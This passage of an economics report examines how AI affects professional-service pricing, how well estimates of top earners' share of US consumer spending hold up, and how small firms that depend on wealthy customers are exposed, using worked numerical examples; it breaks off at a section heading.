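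PwC hasn't published the discounts. The 30% could mean 30% fewer hours, which could lower the price of a $1 million project to $700,000, or 30% more work per hour, which could lower it only to about $769,000. Priest also says that the price cuts have "plateaued" because AI is improving the quality of the service. A client who gets a better system for the same price does gain, but PwC decides to provide the gain as quality, and the client may have preferred the original system for less money.

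Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos explain why clients find it hard to argue. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, model a client who can't see how hard a consultant works and must base the fee on something else. The client can look at the consultant's inputs, such as hours, or at the results. Each is an imperfect guide, and the best contract relies more on the better one:

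weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in inputs ÷ noise in results

Noise here means the variance in each measure that is unrelated to effort. Suppose the noise is 1 for inputs and 4 for results. Results then get a quarter as much weight as inputs, and most of the variable fee depends on hours. When consultants start using AI, two hours of work might represent a quick answer or weeks of preparing the software. If this raises the noise in inputs to 4, the two measures should get equal weight.

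Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect AI to move consulting towards hybrid fees, which combine a fixed amount with a payment that depends on results. McKinsey has said that about a quarter of its fees now depend on outcomes. AI can also make results easier to measure when the consultant installs an AI system in the client's business. For example, the client can count how many cases of fraud the system catches. But if the consultant recommends a new strategy and sales rise by 10%, even perfect sales records won't show how much of the increase came from the strategy and how much from a growing economy.

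The model predicts how clients will pay, not how much they will pay. AI makes the true cost of the work harder for clients to see, and a consultant who knows that cost when the client doesn't can keep part of the saving as extra profit. Clients may also benefit if better contracts make projects more successful, but their share of the gain depends on bargaining power. The paper supports its argument with examples from large firms and has no data on prices. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos disclose that they spoke to three Accenture executives while preparing the paper and that Accenture has funded the Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson works.

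### Translators and other freelancers

In translation, the suppliers are small and the buyer knows exactly what the software can do. Many translators work alone for agencies, which sell to the final client. An agency can machine-translate a text first and hire the translator only to correct it, usually for less per word than a full translation.

Suppose an agency pays a translator 12 cents a word, and she earns $300 a day by translating 2,500 words. The agency then offers her 6 cents a word to correct machine output. If she can correct 5,000 words a day, she still earns $300, and her labour costs the agency half as much per word. If she corrects only 4,000, she earns $240, and part of the agency's saving comes from her lost income. The agency's client benefits only if the agency lowers its own price.

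In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 43% of translators said that generative AI had reduced the income from their work. This effect on suppliers is much stronger than the one seen in law or accounting, but the union surveyed its own members, and those who had lost income may have been more likely to respond. The survey also asked about income, which can fall because translators charge less or because they get less work.

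*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examined freelancers on the online platform Upwork. After the release of ChatGPT, those in the writing occupations most exposed to it got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, so their earnings per job fell by roughly 3%. Freelancers may have cut their prices, or clients may have given them smaller jobs. The result therefore doesn't show whether clients paid less for the same work, even in a market with thousands of competing sellers and public reviews.

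### Comparing the same job

To measure pass-through, researchers would need to compare similar jobs, such as tax returns for restaurants of about the same size, before and after a firm adopts AI. ComplexDiscovery lists the records missing from the legal data, including the hours spent on each task, who did the work, how much the firm wrote off and where it used AI. The comparison would also need the final bill and some measure of quality, such as how often the tax authority finds an error.

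Fees at firms that haven't adopted AI would show how adopters' fees would have changed without it. Suppose both groups charge $1,000 for a tax return, and a year later the adopters charge $990 and the others $1,040. The comparison suggests that AI lowered the adopters' fee by $50, although their clients pay only $10 less than before. If the cost of preparing one more return fell by $100, pass-through was 50%, rather than the 10% implied by the adopters' fees alone.

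If cheap returns from the adopters force the other firms to cut their fees too, the difference between the groups shrinks and the study underestimates pass-through. Comparing towns where many firms adopted AI early with towns where few did would include this effect on rivals. Researchers would also have to follow clients who switch firms, so that they don't mistake a move to a cheaper firm for a price cut.

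Software companies already hold many of these records. Clio has time entries and invoices from tens of thousands of law firms and can identify which of them use its AI. It reports that the firms using its AI record 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms, but revenue per lawyer can rise whether lawyers charge each client more or serve more clients at a lower price.

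## How concentrated consumer spending is

The tenth of Americans with the highest incomes accounted for 49.2% of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to an estimate reported in Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). That was the highest share since the data began in 1989. In the early 1990s the share was roughly 35%, according to FloorDaily's *Top 10% of Americans Accounted for Almost 50% of Spending in Q2* (2025).

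The estimate comes from Mark Zandi, chief economist of the research firm Moody's Analytics. A government survey puts the top tenth's share at only 23%. Nobody records every household's purchases together with its income, so each estimate relies on assumptions, which matter most for rich households.

### How Moody's infers spending

Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that Moody's estimates each income group's spending from its saving, rather than by observing purchases. To estimate saving, Moody's combines a Federal Reserve survey of what households own with national data on the money flowing into and out of financial assets. It then subtracts each group's saving from its disposable (after-tax) income and counts the rest as spending.

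Suppose all households together have $1,000 of disposable income and save $50 of it. If the top tenth of households gets $500 and saves $40, it spends the other $460, which is 48.4% of the $950 that all households spend.

Any error in the income figure carries directly into the spending figure. The original version overstated high earners' income because it divided up disposable income without allowing for their higher tax rates. If the top tenth's after-tax income is really $465, it spends $425 and its share falls to 44.7%, even though actual purchases haven't changed. Moody's later corrected for taxes, and its estimate for 2025 as a whole is 45.8%, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives. The earlier 49.2% covers a different period, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

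More recent estimates are for the top fifth. Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, reports that this group accounts for 60% of spending. The figure is based on Moody's broad measure of spending, personal outlays, which includes interest payments as well as goods and services, so it is not a share of shop sales.

Errors in estimates of saving also affect the estimated share of spending. If the top tenth in the example saved $60 and everyone else ran down their savings by $10, the top tenth's share of spending would be 42.6%. The saving data are also volatile, and the Federal Reserve revises them. In the third quarter of 2025, Moody's estimated that the top tenth's spending was growing by a little over 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, and every other group's by about 3%. Two quarters later, it estimated that the top fifth's was growing by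 6.5%. The top tenth and top fifth are different groups, but a jump that large is more likely to be noise than a sudden change in rich people's spending.

### Why "nearly half" is hard to believe

Antoine Levy, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, has objected to the Moody's figure. The top tenth gets about half of income before tax, but most estimates put its share of disposable income at 30% to 37%. High earners also save a larger share of their income than others, so their share of spending should be lower still.

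Suppose the top tenth gets $350 of the $1,000 of disposable income. To account for 45.8% of the $950 of spending, it would have to spend $435. Everyone else would have $650, spend $515 and save about a fifth of their income.

Levy's ceiling is not absolute, because rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing, and official disposable income leaves out capital gains, the profits from selling assets that have risen in value. But it is much harder to believe that the other 90% of households save a fifth of their income. Gindelsky and Martin (2024) find in *The Polarization of Personal Saving* that the bottom half spends more than it earns. They probably miss some of these households' income, but they would have to be missing a great deal for the 90% to save that much.

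### What the household survey misses

The 23% comes from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households directly about their income and spending. About 20,000 households answer interviews about large or regular purchases, and 11,000 keep diaries of smaller ones. The top tenth of households by income accounted for 22.9% of spending in 2024. These households spent an average of $179,513, slightly less than the year before, according to FRED's *Expenditures*.

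The survey covers what people pay out of their own pockets, including rent. It leaves out mortgage principal and most of what employers and the government spend on people's health care. It includes payments into pensions and personal insurance, which made up 12.4% of the total in 2025, although part of that is saving. Including them probably raises high earners' share of the total.

Other problems lower high earners' measured share of spending, probably by more. People with very high incomes are the least willing to answer, and many respondents forget what they spent on gambling, alcohol and subscriptions. *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* (Hoham and Yang) puts the top fifth's share of income at about 47% in this survey and 60% in the Federal Reserve's survey, which makes a special effort to include rich households.

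Still, the survey would have to be badly wrong for Moody's estimate to be right. If everyone else's answers were correct, households in the top tenth would have to spend an average of about $510,000, nearly three times what they report, to account for 45.8% of consumer spending.

Top-tenth figures for 2025 would show whether the 2024 dip lasted. BLS's *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) gives average spending by fifths, which implies a 38.9% share for the top fifth. That figure rests partly on adjustments because a government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting data in October and November.

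### The government's prototype

The survey captures less than 60% of consumer spending as the national accounts measure it. BLS's *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* describes an experimental attempt to divide up the rest. The bureau starts with the survey, then adds spending on people's behalf, such as employer-paid health insurance and Medicare, and the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. It raises the figures at the very top, where it expects people to under-report their spending, and scales each category up to the national total.

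By this method, the top tenth accounted for 25.7% of spending in 2023, compared with 26.3% in 2000. The bureau ranks households by their spending, adjusted for household size, so these figures appear to be for the biggest spenders, although Horwich describes them as the top tenth by income. The biggest spenders naturally have a larger share of spending than the biggest earners. In Gindelsky and Martin's version for 2017, the top tenth had 27.6% of spending when ranked by spending and 21.4% when ranked by income.

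The top tenth of earners account for a slightly smaller share of consumer spending when health care is included, because health care spending is spread fairly evenly across income groups. Without health care, their share in 2017 would have been about 23%.

A bigger weakness is in Gindelsky and Martin's spending figures for the highest-earning 1% of households. These households had an average disposable income of $1.3 million but spent an average of $222,249, less than the average for the top 5%. This is probably because of how the two surveys were combined. Gindelsky and Martin gave each household in an income survey the spending of a similar household in a spending survey, but required the two to match only on home ownership and on which tenth of the income distribution they were in. A household with an income of $1.3 million could therefore get the spending of one with a fraction of that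 income.

If people report $60 of restaurant meals for every $100 in the national accounts, the bureau raises everybody's restaurant spending by the same proportion, so rich people who left out more than others still end up with too small a share. The adjustment at the top helps, but its size depends partly on judgement. Gindelsky and Martin say that a different but reasonable choice would have added over three percentage points to the share of the biggest-spending 1%.

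### The level and the trend

Zandi told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45% figure, but he is more confident that the share has risen a lot over the past 30 to 35 years. The Dallas Fed economists Hoham and Yang used his method with the correction for taxes and found a smaller rise.

| Estimate | Group | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, before the tax correction | Top tenth by income | about 35%, early 1990s | 49.2%, mid-2025 |
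| Moody's, reported in 2026 | Top fifth by income | 50%, late 1990s | 60%, early 2026 |
| Hoham and Yang | Top fifth by income | 53%, 1990s | 57%, 2020 to mid-2025 |
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys | Top tenth by income | 23.5%, 2014 | 22.9%, 2024 |
| BLS prototype | Top tenth by spending | 26.3%, 2000 | 25.7%, 2023 |

Hoham and Yang average over several years, which reduces noise and may partly explain why they find a rise of four points and Moody's finds ten. Their level is nearly the same as Zandi's for the same period, but this only weakly supports his estimate because both infer spending in the same way. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* cites another estimate by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, which puts the wealthiest households' share at roughly 40% for the past 25 years.

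The flat trend in the government survey could also be wrong if the survey misses a larger share of rich people's spending now than it used to. Suppose the top tenth used to spend $25 of every $100, and everybody reported the same proportion of their spending. The survey would correctly show a 25% share. Now suppose the top tenth spends $30 but reports only $15, while everyone else spends $70 and reports $45. The survey would still show 25%, even though the true share had risen to 30%.

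Something like this may have happened, because the survey has captured a shrinking share of national spending over the decades. The prototype scales its totals up but takes its distribution mainly from the same survey answers, so the two flat trends are one piece of evidence. The prototype also ends in 2023. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* reports that the top tenth's share of disposable income in 2024 was the highest since the series began in 2000. High earners may have saved the extra money, but if they spent more, the prototype wouldn't show it yet.

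### Whether spending has become K-shaped

Arguments about the K-shaped economy concern spending growth, which is easier to measure than a group's share of all consumer spending. The New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026) uses purchases by a panel of 200,000 people, recorded by the market research firm Numerator. The data cover retail spending other than cars, and their total has closely followed the Census Bureau's retail sales figures.

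From January 2023 to March 2026, retail spending after inflation rose by about 7.6% among households earning more than $125,000 a year, 3% among those earning $40,000 to $125,000, and just over 1% among those earning less than $40,000. The New York Fed calculated inflation separately for each group because poorer households spend their money on different things. Most of the gap opened in 2023, after pandemic support for low- and middle-income households had ended. From 2018 to early 2022, spending had mostly grown faster among lower-income groups.

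At these growth rates, high earners can account for most of the growth in retail spending while their share of the total rises very little. Suppose the high-income group starts with $40 of every $100 of retail spending, the middle group with $45 and the low-income group with $15. After three years of growth at the New York Fed's rates, total spending is about $104.50. The high-income group accounts for $3 of the extra $4.50, or two-thirds, but its share rises only from 40% to 41.2%.

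This also explains why Horwich, using the same panel two months earlier, called the trend subtle, if there was one at all. He started in 2020 and found that spending, not adjusted for inflation, had grown by 36% in the high-income group and 29% in the low-income group. He too found that the gap had widened mainly in 2023.

A reader of the New York Fed's article objected that fixed income brackets exaggerate the gap between income groups, because a household earning under $40,000 can't raise its spending much without leaving its bracket, while the top bracket has no upper limit. The researchers replied that households moving into the top bracket lower its average spending. For example, a household whose income rises from $120,000 to $130,000 joins as one of the bracket's poorest members. They also found that, over such short periods, fixed brackets and equal-sized groups give similar results.

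The split appears much later in Bank of America's data, which divide card customers into thirds by income. Horwich reports that the groups' spending growth didn't diverge until mid-2025, when spending by the lowest third shrank. It then stayed nearly flat until early 2026. The retail panel shows no such wide split in 2025.

Both can be right because the data cover different purchases. If a well-off couple buys the same groceries as last year but spends more on flights and hotels, its card spending rises but its retail spending doesn't. The New York Fed found that spending had grown faster in each income bracket above $125,000 than in the one below it, except among households earning $250,000 or more. It notes that those households spend heavily on services the panel doesn't fully cover, such as expensive restaurants, education and insurance. The bank's data should include more of those services,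 but they cover only that bank's customers and presumably miss most rent. They could also show a fall in spending when a household starts paying in cash more often.

The gap may have narrowed since. Bank of America noted a slight narrowing in February 2026. At the payment company Stripe, the share of payments from high-income postcodes rose in 2025, then fell back to its earlier level in the first two months of 2026. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reports newer signs of narrowing in August and economists' warnings that poorer households may be borrowing to keep up.

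In July, however, Zandi's *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026) reported that spending by the top fifth had grown by close to 4% a year after inflation for three years, while everyone else's had hardly grown. Total growth for the top fifth would be about 12%, well above the New York Fed's 7.6% for households with incomes over $125,000. The panel's poor coverage of services could account for some of the difference, but spending by its middle-income group did grow, if slowly.

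### People with more wealth than income

All the estimates of the top earners' share also rank households by income, which can misplace wealthy people. A retired business owner might have $8 million in shares but a yearly income of $70,000 from dividends and a pension. If she sells some shares each year and spends $250,000, the ranking still puts her near the middle, and her spending makes ordinary households look better off than they are.

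Many of the households that spend the most seem not to be among the highest earners. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) estimates that 4.3% of households were in the top tenth for both income and spending in 2023, so most top earners were not top spenders. In Gindelsky and Martin's data for 2017, people aged 61 or over headed 49% of the top-spending tenth of households but 29% of the top-earning tenth. The top-spending 1% spent an average of $871,545 on disposable incomes of about $300,000.

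Some of these people were probably selling assets or borrowing against them. Others may have under-reported their income or bought an expensive car that year. Ranking spending by wealth would help separate these cases, but none of these sources does so. The United States has more than 1,100 billionaires, and a survey of a few thousand households is unlikely to include any. The survey that Moody's uses covers the very rich better, but Moody's still sorts households by income.

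### From national shares to a firm's customers

The top tenth of earners almost certainly accounts for at least a fifth of American consumer spending. The share is probably between a quarter and two-fifths, because the household survey misses too much of top earners' spending and Moody's figure implies that everyone else saves an implausible amount. Moody's "nearly half" was an estimate rather than a measurement, and the company has since lowered it. Retail data do support the claim that high earners' spending has grown faster since 2023, but whether their share has risen much over several decades is still uncertain.

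Even an exact national figure wouldn't describe any one firm's customers. In 2017, the top tenth of earners accounted for 14% of spending on health care and 16% on groceries, but 26.5% at restaurants and hotels and 27.5% on recreation, according to Gindelsky and Martin. All of these shares are probably too low, but the differences between them suggest that restaurants depend more on high earners than grocers do.

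Restaurants differ from each other just as much. Suppose a town has a diner beside a factory and a restaurant with a tasting menu, each with sales of $1 million a year. The top tenth of earners provides 5% of sales at the diner and 55% at the tasting-menu restaurant. That averages to 30%, which is close to a plausible national average but far from the share at either business.

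## What dependence on wealthy customers does to small firms

A hypothetical local restaurant has $1,000,000 in annual revenue and makes $80,000 in profit. Its variable costs, which rise and fall with sales, are 60% of revenue and consist mostly of food and hourly wages. Its other $320,000 in costs is fixed. When customers spend a dollar less, the restaurant's costs fall by 60 cents and its profit falls by 40 cents.

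Suppose customers from the top tenth of households by income then cut their spending at the restaurant by 15%. The damage depends on how much of the restaurant's revenue comes from them. The shares below, 46% and 23%, are close to the two rival estimates of the top tenth's share of national spending, but a single restaurant's share could be well outside that range.

| Share of revenue from the top tenth | 46% | 23% |
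|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $69,000 | $34,500 |
| Lost profit | $27,600 | $13,800 |
| Remaining profit | $52,400 | $66,200 |

The restaurant makes a profit in both cases, but it also needs enough cash to pay its debts. If the owner has to repay $60,000 of a loan this year, she can make the payment in the second case but is $7,600 short in the first. At first, she may also lose more than 40 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, because a half-empty dining room still needs a cook and a waiter.

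### How AI changes the risk

Suppose AI takes over the restaurant's phone orders and bookings. Each year it replaces $50,000 of hourly workers' wages and costs $20,000, however many people call.

| | Before AI | With AI, owner keeps the saving | With AI, customers get the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $970,000 |
| Variable costs | $600,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
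| Fixed costs | $320,000 | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Profit | $80,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit lost per dollar of missing sales | 40 cents | 45 cents | 43 cents |
| Profit after the top tenth (46% of revenue) spend 15% less | $52,400 | $78,950 | $51,020 |
| Fall in sales that wipes out the profit | 20% | 24% | 19% |

When a restaurant owner replaces wages she could cut in a quiet month with an AI bill she can't, each lost dollar of sales reduces her profit by more. If she keeps the saving, the restaurant is still safer than before, because it has more profit to absorb a drop in sales.

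If competition forces the owner to pass the saving on to customers, the restaurant earns the same profit as before but is slightly more vulnerable to a fall in sales. The difference is only one percentage point here, but it would be larger if AI replaced more of the hourly staff. The owner could avoid this added risk by finding a supplier that charges per order. If the same $20,000 rose and fell with sales, it would again take a 20% fall in sales to wipe out the profit.

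### When wealthy customers stayed at home

In the spring of 2020, wealthy Americans suddenly stopped going out. Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2020), in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, used card payments to track small businesses' revenue by postcode and local rents to measure each area's affluence. Between January and mid-April, revenue fell by 61% in the 5% of postcodes with the highest rents and by 31% in the 5% with the lowest.

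At those rates, the example restaurant would lose about $13,700 a month in the expensive area and $3,700 in the cheap one. With $30,000 in the bank and no help, it would last just over two months in the first and about eight in the second. Small businesses in the highest-rent postcodes also laid off 30% of their staff within two weeks, compared with 15% in the lowest-rent ones.

The gap was similar between postcodes in the same county and between businesses in the same industry. Only part of it was explained by some rich families leaving town. Small businesses also lost more revenue in counties where the top 1% had a larger share of income, while a county's poverty rate made little difference. This suggests that the missing customers were mainly rich. The revenue figures don't show how many businesses closed for good.

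The pandemic losses do not show that wealthy areas are riskier in an ordinary recession. Wealthy customers still had money during the pandemic, but they were afraid of infection. Purchases that required personal contact made up less than a third of card spending before the pandemic but 57% of the fall in spending. The pattern was the reverse between 2007 and 2010, when the poorest quarter of counties accounted for 29% of job losses and the richest quarter for 21%. Almost all of the fall in consumer spending in that recession was on goods, so a restaurant with rich customers may have been safer than a furniture shop with poor ones.

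Professional firms may depend less on their neighbours' spending. In 2020, job adverts requiring more education fell by about as much in expensive counties as in cheap ones. Chetty and colleagues note that many of these jobs are in industries that sell beyond the local area. The hypothetical bookkeeping practice has less of this protection if its clients are nearby restaurants.

Small businesses as a whole didn't regain their earlier revenue until September 2021, months after total consumer spending had recovered. Shoppers had moved towards large online retailers, so the shock probably helped some large firms at small ones' expense.

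For more recent years, the New York Fed's panel records household spending, not firms' sales. After inflation, low-income households' retail spending fell in 2023 and regained its January 2023 level only in mid-2024. From January 2023 to March 2026, retail spending grew 7.6% among high-income households and just over 1% among low-income households. If two shops with the restaurant's costs had increased their sales at those rates, the first would have gained about $30,000 in annual profit and the second about $4,000. Firms with rich customers do better in this comparison, but the households may have spent the extra money at chains or online.

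### Share prices and local jobs

The effect of falling share prices on spending is hard to measure because investors often sell when they expect a recession, which would reduce spending anyway. To address this problem, Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, compared about 2,900 American counties over 92 quarters. They estimated residents' stock wealth mainly from the dividends on their tax returns. If people spend more because their shares have gone up, a national rise in share prices should help local businesses more in counties where residents own more shares.

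Jobs in shops, hotels, restaurants and housebuilding grew faster in those counties after share prices rose. Jobs in factories, farms and mines, which sell mostly to customers elsewhere, did not. If rising share prices had only reflected a stronger economy, the factories should have benefited too.

A fall in share prices has a modest effect on local businesses. Suppose residents' shares are worth twice the county's annual wages, and share prices fall by 20%, a loss equal to 40% of annual wages. If a fall has the opposite effect of an equal rise, shops, hotels and restaurants would have about 0.8% fewer jobs and 1.3% smaller payrolls seven quarters later than they otherwise would. These figures combine independent cafés with local branches of national chains, so they don't show how much of the loss small firms would bear.

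Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that households spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each additional dollar of stock wealth. A household that loses $400,000 on $2 million of shares would spend $12,800 less a year. If it normally spends $180,000, about the average for the top tenth in the government's survey, that is a 7% cut. The 15% cut in the restaurant example would require either a much bigger fall in share prices or a household that cuts restaurant meals before other spending. The second seems quite likely, since restaurant meals are easier to cut than mortgage payments.

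### The AI boom as a source of customers

A restaurant can gain from AI without using it if its customers own shares that have risen on hopes for AI and spend more as a result. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, gives this wealth effect as one reason people say AI has kept the United States out of recession.

In *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (Pringle, 2026), Innes McFee, chief executive of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, says that AI has raised American household wealth by more than 7%, with most of the gain going to people with high incomes. McFee expects this wealth effect to keep the economy K-shaped until about 2035. He thinks AI could eventually narrow the gap, but only once it makes low-skilled workers more productive and raises their wages.

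If a household's wealth rose 7% to $3 million, the gain would be about $196,000. At 3.2 cents of extra spending per dollar gained, the household would spend about $6,300 more a year, a rise of about 3.5% on spending of $180,000. If all the restaurant's top-tenth customers raised their spending there by 3.5%, and they supplied 46% of its revenue, its profit would rise by about $6,400. That is much less than the $30,000 the restaurant could save by using AI, but a competitor couldn't compete the $6,400 away just by buying the same software.

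Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the AI boom. He estimates that data-centre construction and equipment have raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Rising share prices roughly double the boost, to about 0.6%. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's release.

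The boom can also hurt small firms whose customers own few shares. The economy was already close to full employment and inflation was above target, so in the model the central bank raises interest rates to restrain the extra demand. Higher rates discourage housebuilding, so a small builder in a town with few shareholders could lose work because of higher mortgage costs without gaining any newly rich customers.

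The model predicts that if data-centre spending fell back and the gains on AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be "nothing resembling a recession", although Furman cautions that this is just one model and leaves open whether the effect would be so mild. Even if the model is right about the national economy, businesses that get half their sales from shareholders would be hurt more.

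### Many customers with the same shares

Having many customers normally protects a business, because they rarely all cut back at once. Suppose the restaurant's $460,000 of top-tenth revenue comes from 300 regulars who spend similar amounts. If each has a one-in-ten chance of cutting spending by 15% in a given year, for unrelated reasons such as a divorce or a lost job, about 30 will. That costs the restaurant about $2,760 of profit each year, which the owner can plan for.

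If the customers all own similar shares and cut back together one year in ten, the average annual loss is still $2,760, but the restaurant loses nothing for nine years and $27,600 in the tenth. Attracting another 300 customers with the same investments wouldn't reduce this risk, but attracting some who live on salaries or state pensions might.

The same problem can affect a professional firm that looks well diversified. No client supplies more than 1% of the bookkeeping practice's revenue. But if 40 of its clients are restaurants in one wealthy district, a fall in share prices could put them all under pressure to cut costs at the same time. Unlike the 40 restaurants with one owner, they couldn't bargain as a group, but they could still fail together. If ten closed, the practice would lose $28,000 a year, assuming it charges its current fee and AI has reduced its labour costs.

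AI could also link the restaurant's costs to share prices. If AI companies' shares fell sharply, investors might stop subsidising AI tools, and the restaurant's software bill could rise just as its customers were cutting back. Competition among AI providers would limit the increase, and if cheaper AI had caused the fall in share prices, the bill could even go down.

### Whether rich shoppers buy from small producers

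Faber and Fally (2017), in *Firm Heterogeneity in Consumption Baskets*, found that richer American households bought packaged goods from larger producers than poorer households did. They combined households' purchases with sales records from about 27,000 shops between 2006 and 2014. Within narrow categories such as shampoo, the richest fifth of households bought from producers that were on average 20% larger than those supplying the poorest fifth.

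Richer households value quality more than poorer ones do. Making a better product raises fixed costs such as design and testing, and a large producer can spread these over more sales. Large producers also charge less for a given quality, which attracts poorer shoppers, but this effect is weaker. So when more spending moves to rich households, large producers tend to gain. In Faber and Fally's simulations, most of the firms that close make lower-quality goods.

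They also found that rich shoppers were only slightly less sensitive to price than poor ones. This weakens the idea, at least for businesses that sell groceries or toiletries, that a business can keep what it saves by using AI because its wealthy customers won't notice the price.

Competition may stop producers from profiting for long from growing demand among rich customers. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, studied American retail prices from 2004 to 2015. Annual inflation was about 0.66 percentage points lower for the richest fifth of households than for the poorest fifth. As demand for the things rich people buy grew, firms launched more products for these customers, and competition reduced profit margins on existing products. To check that growing demand was the cause, he used changes in the size of age, education and other groups, which shift demand for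 reasons unrelated to any one product's price. Where demand grew one percentage point faster, inflation for existing products was about 0.42 percentage points lower.

Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. Suppose ordinary spinach sells for $1 a bag in both years, and a small organic grower spends 20 cents a bag more than an ordinary grower. The organic grower would earn 40 cents more per bag than the ordinary grower in 2004 but 13 cents less in 2015, even though the organic market had grown enormously. New products give small firms a way into the market, but the price figures don't show whether small or large firms launched them.

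The most encouraging result for small producers comes from *The Rise of Niche Consumption* (Neiman and Vavra, 2019), which tracked American households' grocery purchases from 2004 to 2016. Each household spent a growing share of its money on a few favourite products, but those favourites increasingly differed between households. For example, suppose two households each split $10 equally between coffees A and B. Later, one spends $8 on new coffee C and $2 on A, while the other spends $8 on new coffee D and $2 on B. Each household's spending has become more concentrated, but the best-selling coffee now has 40% of the market instead of 50%.

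That leaves more room for a small roaster with an unusual product, and AI could help it design the packaging and write the adverts. But the study measures the popularity of products, not the size of the companies behind them, so coffees C and D may both belong to the same multinational. Neiman and Vavra attribute the change mainly to the growing number of products on sale. They found it within income groups as well, so a widening gap between rich and poor did not cause it. A small firm might therefore find a niche without needing rich customers.

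These three studies rely mainly on products with barcodes, so they provide little evidence about the personal services that Imas expects richer people to spend more on. A local restaurant can't spread the cost of a good waiter over national sales, as a shampoo maker can with the cost of a better formula, so the advantage of size may be much weaker in these services.

### Rich households and bank loans

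Small firms can also suffer when top incomes rise, because rich people keep a smaller share of their savings in bank deposits. Deposits make up about two-thirds of the financial wealth of the lowest-income fifth of American households, but less than a fifth for the top tenth, who hold more shares and bonds. Banks use deposits to make loans, and small firms rely on those loans because they can't easily sell shares or bonds to investors.

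*Income Inequality and Job Creation* (Doerr, Drechsel and Lee, 2026) compares American states from 1980 to 2015. When the top tenth's share of income rose by ten percentage points, small firms' net job creation rate (jobs gained minus jobs lost, as a share of employment) fell by 1.2 points relative to large firms'. Banks in states where the share rose paid more to attract deposits, charged more for business loans and made fewer of them.

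A booming industry could raise a state's top incomes and help its large firms, so the researchers predicted each state's top income share from its 1970 level and the trend in other states. They found similar effects when they left out industries that sell mainly to local customers, which suggests the cause was not a change in what people bought. In their model, rising top incomes account for about 13% of the growth in large firms' share of employment since 1980.

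A restaurant in a wealthy suburb could therefore have full tables and still pay more for a loan to expand its kitchen or get through a bad year.

### Linking AI, customers and survival

None of these studies tracks a firm's use of AI, its customers' incomes and its survival together, so they provide no direct evidence on whether AI makes a business with rich customers more or less likely to survive a fall in share prices.

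Banks may have much of the data needed to study whether using AI affects small firms' survival after a fall in share prices. JPMorganChase Institute has tracked small firms' payments for AI, and Chetty and colleagues cite research that observed the incomes and spending of the same bank's household customers. Researchers could combine such records to compare firms that used AI with firms that didn't, choosing firms that had similar sales, debts and customers before the fall. They could then see which were still open two years later. They would also have to account for how well each firm was run.

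A small fall in share prices might not be enough for such a test. Chetty and colleagues say their local data can reliably detect employment changes of about four percentage points in large urban areas, but the 20% fall in the county example reduced jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants by only 0.8%. Records that identify each firm's own customers could show a larger effect by separating the tasting-menu restaurant from the nearby diner.

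## Whether cheaper services bring new customers or replace the firm

A small firm that relies on wealthy customers could reduce its risk by finding other customers, and AI may make its services cheap enough for people who couldn't afford them before. But the same AI may let those people do the work themselves instead of hiring the firm.

In economics, a market is missing when buyers want a service but nobody can supply it profitably at a price they will pay. Gautam Mukunda, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, argues that American professional services are full of missing markets. Accountants charge $150 to $400 an hour, and preparing a small business's taxes costs $500 to $2,500. A client can hire a lawyer for $2,000 an hour or for $100, but not for $10. A freelancer won't pay an accountant $500 to save $300 in tax. If AI let the accountant charge $200 and still make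 a profit, both would gain.

### A $2,000 legal job for $500

Suppose a lawyer who works alone negotiates 50 shop leases a year for $2,000 each. Each lease costs her $1,400, including pay for her own time, so she has $100,000 of revenue and $30,000 of profit. She then starts using AI and cuts the fee to $500. Her revenue now rises only if she negotiates more than 200 leases a year, four times as many as before. If the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price, it must be above one for that to happen. At an elasticity of 1.5, the number of leases would grow eightfold, and at 0.5 it would double.

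Her profit depends on what each lease now costs her:

| New cost per lease | Profit per lease at $500 | Leases needed to earn $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $300 | 100 |
| $350 | $150 | 200 |
| $450 | $50 | 600 |

At a cost of $200, she earns her old profit on half her old revenue. That cost may be hard to reach, because much of the work on a small job isn't drafting. She still has to find the client, check for conflicts of interest, ask what the client wants and collect the money.

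She could also keep the $2,000 service and sell a basic version for $500. If the basic version costs her $350 to provide, 100 new clients add $15,000 in profit. But she loses $450 in profit for each existing client who switches, so 34 switchers would more than cancel the gain. If nobody switches, the new clients provide a third of her revenue. That would give her some protection if her original clients were all shops in wealthy districts and the new ones were elsewhere.

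### Need and willingness to pay

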